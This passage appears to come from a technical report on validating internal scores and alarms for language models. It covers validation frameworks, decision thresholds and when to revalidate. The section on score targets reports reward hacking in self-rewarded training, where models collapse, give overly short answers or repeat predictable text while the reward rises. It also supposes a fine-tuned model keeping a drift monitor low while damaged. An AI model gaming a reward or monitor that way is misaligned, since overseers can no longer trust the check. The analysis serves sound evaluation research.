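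Most of their eight recommendations apply directly to internal scores. Researchers should define the property, measure only that property, choose representative test items, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. The choice of items affects what a score can predict. For example, a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so its results may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a test of 500 short English questions may miss damage to a model's ability to write code.

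Error analysis could uncover that problem. If eight of the ten damaged versions that the drift score missed had been fine-tuned on code, the developer would know which prompts to add.

The other two recommendations, on reused datasets and contamination, need some adapting for internal scores. There may be no answers for a model to memorise, but its hidden states may still differ between familiar and unfamiliar text. Researchers should therefore record where the prompts came from and keep some of them unpublished.

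### Five dimensions for claims about mechanisms

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting five results separately. Its framework is designed for methods that explain behaviour by identifying parts of a model, so only some of it applies to an aggregate score.

| Dimension | Question | For the drift score |
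|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores of a model's parts match the effects of changing them? | Does not apply, because the score does not rate individual parts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | No direct equivalent, though the share of damage missed is related |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and wordings? | Partly covered by the reliability and choices lines |
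| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Not tested |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict behaviour or fix errors? | Could test whether evaluators find more damage with the score than without it |

Barez and colleagues also ask for baselines such as random directions, but none of their five dimensions is specifically about model size or text length. A researcher who reported results for all five could therefore still miss a confound.

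Some of the suggested metrics also depend on how many tests the researcher runs. To measure specificity, Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an intervention has an effect of 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each of two controls, its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With eight such controls, the same intervention has a specificity of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Their measure of sensitivity to settings divides the range of results by their average, and the range can grow but not shrink as a researcher tries more settings. Researchers therefore need to report the number of tests with both metrics. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics may suit particular cases better and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

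### Two ways to reach a verdict

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. A claim must meet every requirement of a tier to reach it, so its weakest kind of evidence limits the verdict. A claim can move beyond "proposed" only if researchers show that disrupting the proposed mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random parts of the same size.

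Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies these rules to a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which performs the name-completion task that Mahale studied. When researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The study still rates the evidence only "causally suggestive" because, among other gaps, nobody had systematically tested whether removing the heads also harms performance on other tasks, and the 87 per cent figure had no confidence interval.

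*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) starts from a score's intended use. In its example, a college uses one cutoff on an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. This assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant skills reliably, and that the cutoff is appropriate. It also assumes that the remedial course helps the students who take it and would do little for those who pass the test. The college needs evidence for these assumptions, especially the most doubtful ones.

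For the drift alarm, the corresponding assumptions are that repeated measurements give similar scores, that the score predicts damage in new versions, and that 0.20 is a sensible threshold. We must also assume that the full evaluation finds the damage and that running it on versions below the threshold would have little benefit. None of these assumptions requires drift to cause damage.

The two approaches therefore disagree about this score. Under Kane's approach, the developer could use the alarm if the remaining risk is acceptable. On Mechanistic Validity's scale, the claim stays at "proposed" because there was no intervention. That rating is reasonable for the claim that drift causes damage, but it is a poor reason to reject the alarm. The scale was also designed for claims that a circuit carries out a particular computation, not for alarms.

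If the developer instead wanted to penalise drift during training to prevent damage, the causal claim would become an assumption under Kane's approach. The evidence would then be insufficient under both approaches.

In Kane's approach, strong evidence for one assumption cannot make up for the failure of another. Lane (1999), in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, quotes a later paper in which Kane and two colleagues write that an argument is "only as strong as its weakest link". A reliability of 0.93 would not justify using the alarm if the full evaluation failed to find damage. The approaches differ mainly in that Mechanistic Validity applies the same requirements to every claim, while Kane includes only those that the intended use needs.

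Because Kane's approach is flexible, a developer could leave out an awkward assumption. Kane warns about hidden assumptions and reports Messick's complaint that testers often rely on a single convenient kind of evidence. A fixed list makes omissions easier to notice, so it makes sense to complete every line of the record for every score, then decide, based on the intended use, which gaps rule the score out for that use.

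### When a single number is enough

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects any single summary score because two claims with the same score can rest on very different evidence. This is a good reason to publish the full record. But Mechanistic Validity's five tiers also form a single scale, and a developer deciding whether to evaluate a version has to reduce all the evidence to a yes or a no.

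One number can be enough to decide whether to run a full evaluation. Suppose the evaluation costs 1 unit and always finds damage, and releasing a damaged version costs 10. Evaluation is then worthwhile if the probability of damage is above 10 per cent. The developer may make many measurements, but they affect this decision only through that probability.

In the invented record, 48 per cent of flagged versions were damaged (30 of 62), compared with 7 per cent of the others (10 of 138). The developer should therefore evaluate the flagged versions and release the rest. If releasing a damaged version cost 20 units instead, evaluation would be worthwhile whenever the chance of damage exceeded 5 per cent. Both groups exceed that level, so the developer should then evaluate every version, and an alarm with this threshold would not save any evaluations.

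Rankings and model selection also require a single order, but depend on stronger assumptions. The score must measure the same thing in every model compared, whereas the drift alarm only has to work for versions of one model. The score must predict the outcome that matters for the choice, and a high value on one component must really make up for a low value on another.

### What happens when a score becomes a target

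In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to improve scores of its own confidence. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely, and here the rewards came from the model itself instead of from correct answers.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered each mathematics problem several times and was rewarded for answers that matched its most common one. At first, accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose at least as much as in training with correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the training settings, but nearly all of them eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

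Their mathematical analysis explains why this reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If p is the share of responses that give the most common answer, a full round of optimisation changes it to

new share = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model close to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent over three rounds. Each round of actual training moves only part of this distance, but in the same direction, whether or not the answer is correct. In a related experiment with an entropy-based reward, He and colleagues trained the model separately on 25 problems. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse on only three.

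They also compared rewards based on next-token probabilities, which are internal signals, and found that the formula affected how training failed. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. At 0.9 per token, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens but only 0.00003 for 100, and the model learned to give overly short answers. Two other rewards used per-token averages, and the model learned to repeat predictable text. Braun and colleagues had found the same weakness in their experiment with filler text, where counting lowered average entropy without changing the answer. Before training on a score, researchers can therefore use filler tests to look for ways a model might exploit it.

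*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tested another confidence score, self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from being equal. Training the model to maximise this score directly raised accuracy at first but ended in collapse. Using the score only to weight responses relative to each other kept training stable. In work by He and colleagues, self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to degrade, so the choice of score and training method can at least delay the problem. Training on small datasets also avoided collapse.

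According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy is informative if the model already assigns enough probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the target problems. A researcher can check both conditions before training, but has to check the correlation again during training because the model's responses change.

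Selecting candidates by a score can also make it overstate their quality, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a score correlates 0.5 with quality, both are normally distributed, and a developer picks the candidate with the highest score. With 10 candidates, the one chosen will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the score and 0.8 on quality. With 1,000, the figures are 3.2 and 1.6. Choosing from more candidates improves quality, but the score overstates it by more. Training on the score can cause larger errors because it can produce models unlike any in the validation study, as the collapsed models were.

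If the developer penalised drift during fine-tuning, the model could learn to preserve the distances between the 500 prompts at layer 16 while changing elsewhere. The score would then stay low even for a damaged version of the model. The developer would need to assess the damage with tasks not used in training, and ideally keep a second set of prompts for the alarm.

### When to validate the score again

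If the formula, layer, prompts or scoring software changes, the developer has to repeat the reliability and baseline tests, and usually set a new threshold. For a new model family or training recipe, they have to compare the score with the criterion again. If the score is used for a new purpose, they have to write out its assumptions again, because the old evidence may not cover them.

Better evidence can also weaken an earlier conclusion. Mechanistic Validity reports that the name-completion circuit's score fell from 87 per cent to below 50 per cent when later researchers used other methods.

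An alarm can also become less useful even if its accuracy stays the same. Of the 200 versions in the record, 20 per cent were damaged. If better fine-tuning cuts this to 5 per cent and the alarm still flags 75 per cent of damaged versions and 20 per cent of the others, only about 16 per cent of flagged versions will be damaged. The developer would then have to reconsider whether every flagged version is worth evaluating.

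Selecting candidates by score can make a working score look as if it has failed. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, keeping only the top tenth of candidates by score would reduce the correlation among them to about 0.23. Checking only those candidates would underestimate how well the score works across the full range.

Similarly, if after the initial study the developer evaluates only versions that the drift alarm flags, they will have no new data on the damage it misses. They should therefore keep evaluating a random sample of unflagged versions. At the original rate of 7 per cent, a sample of 100 would contain about seven damaged versions, so finding 15 would be strong evidence that the alarm had become less reliable or that damage had become more common.
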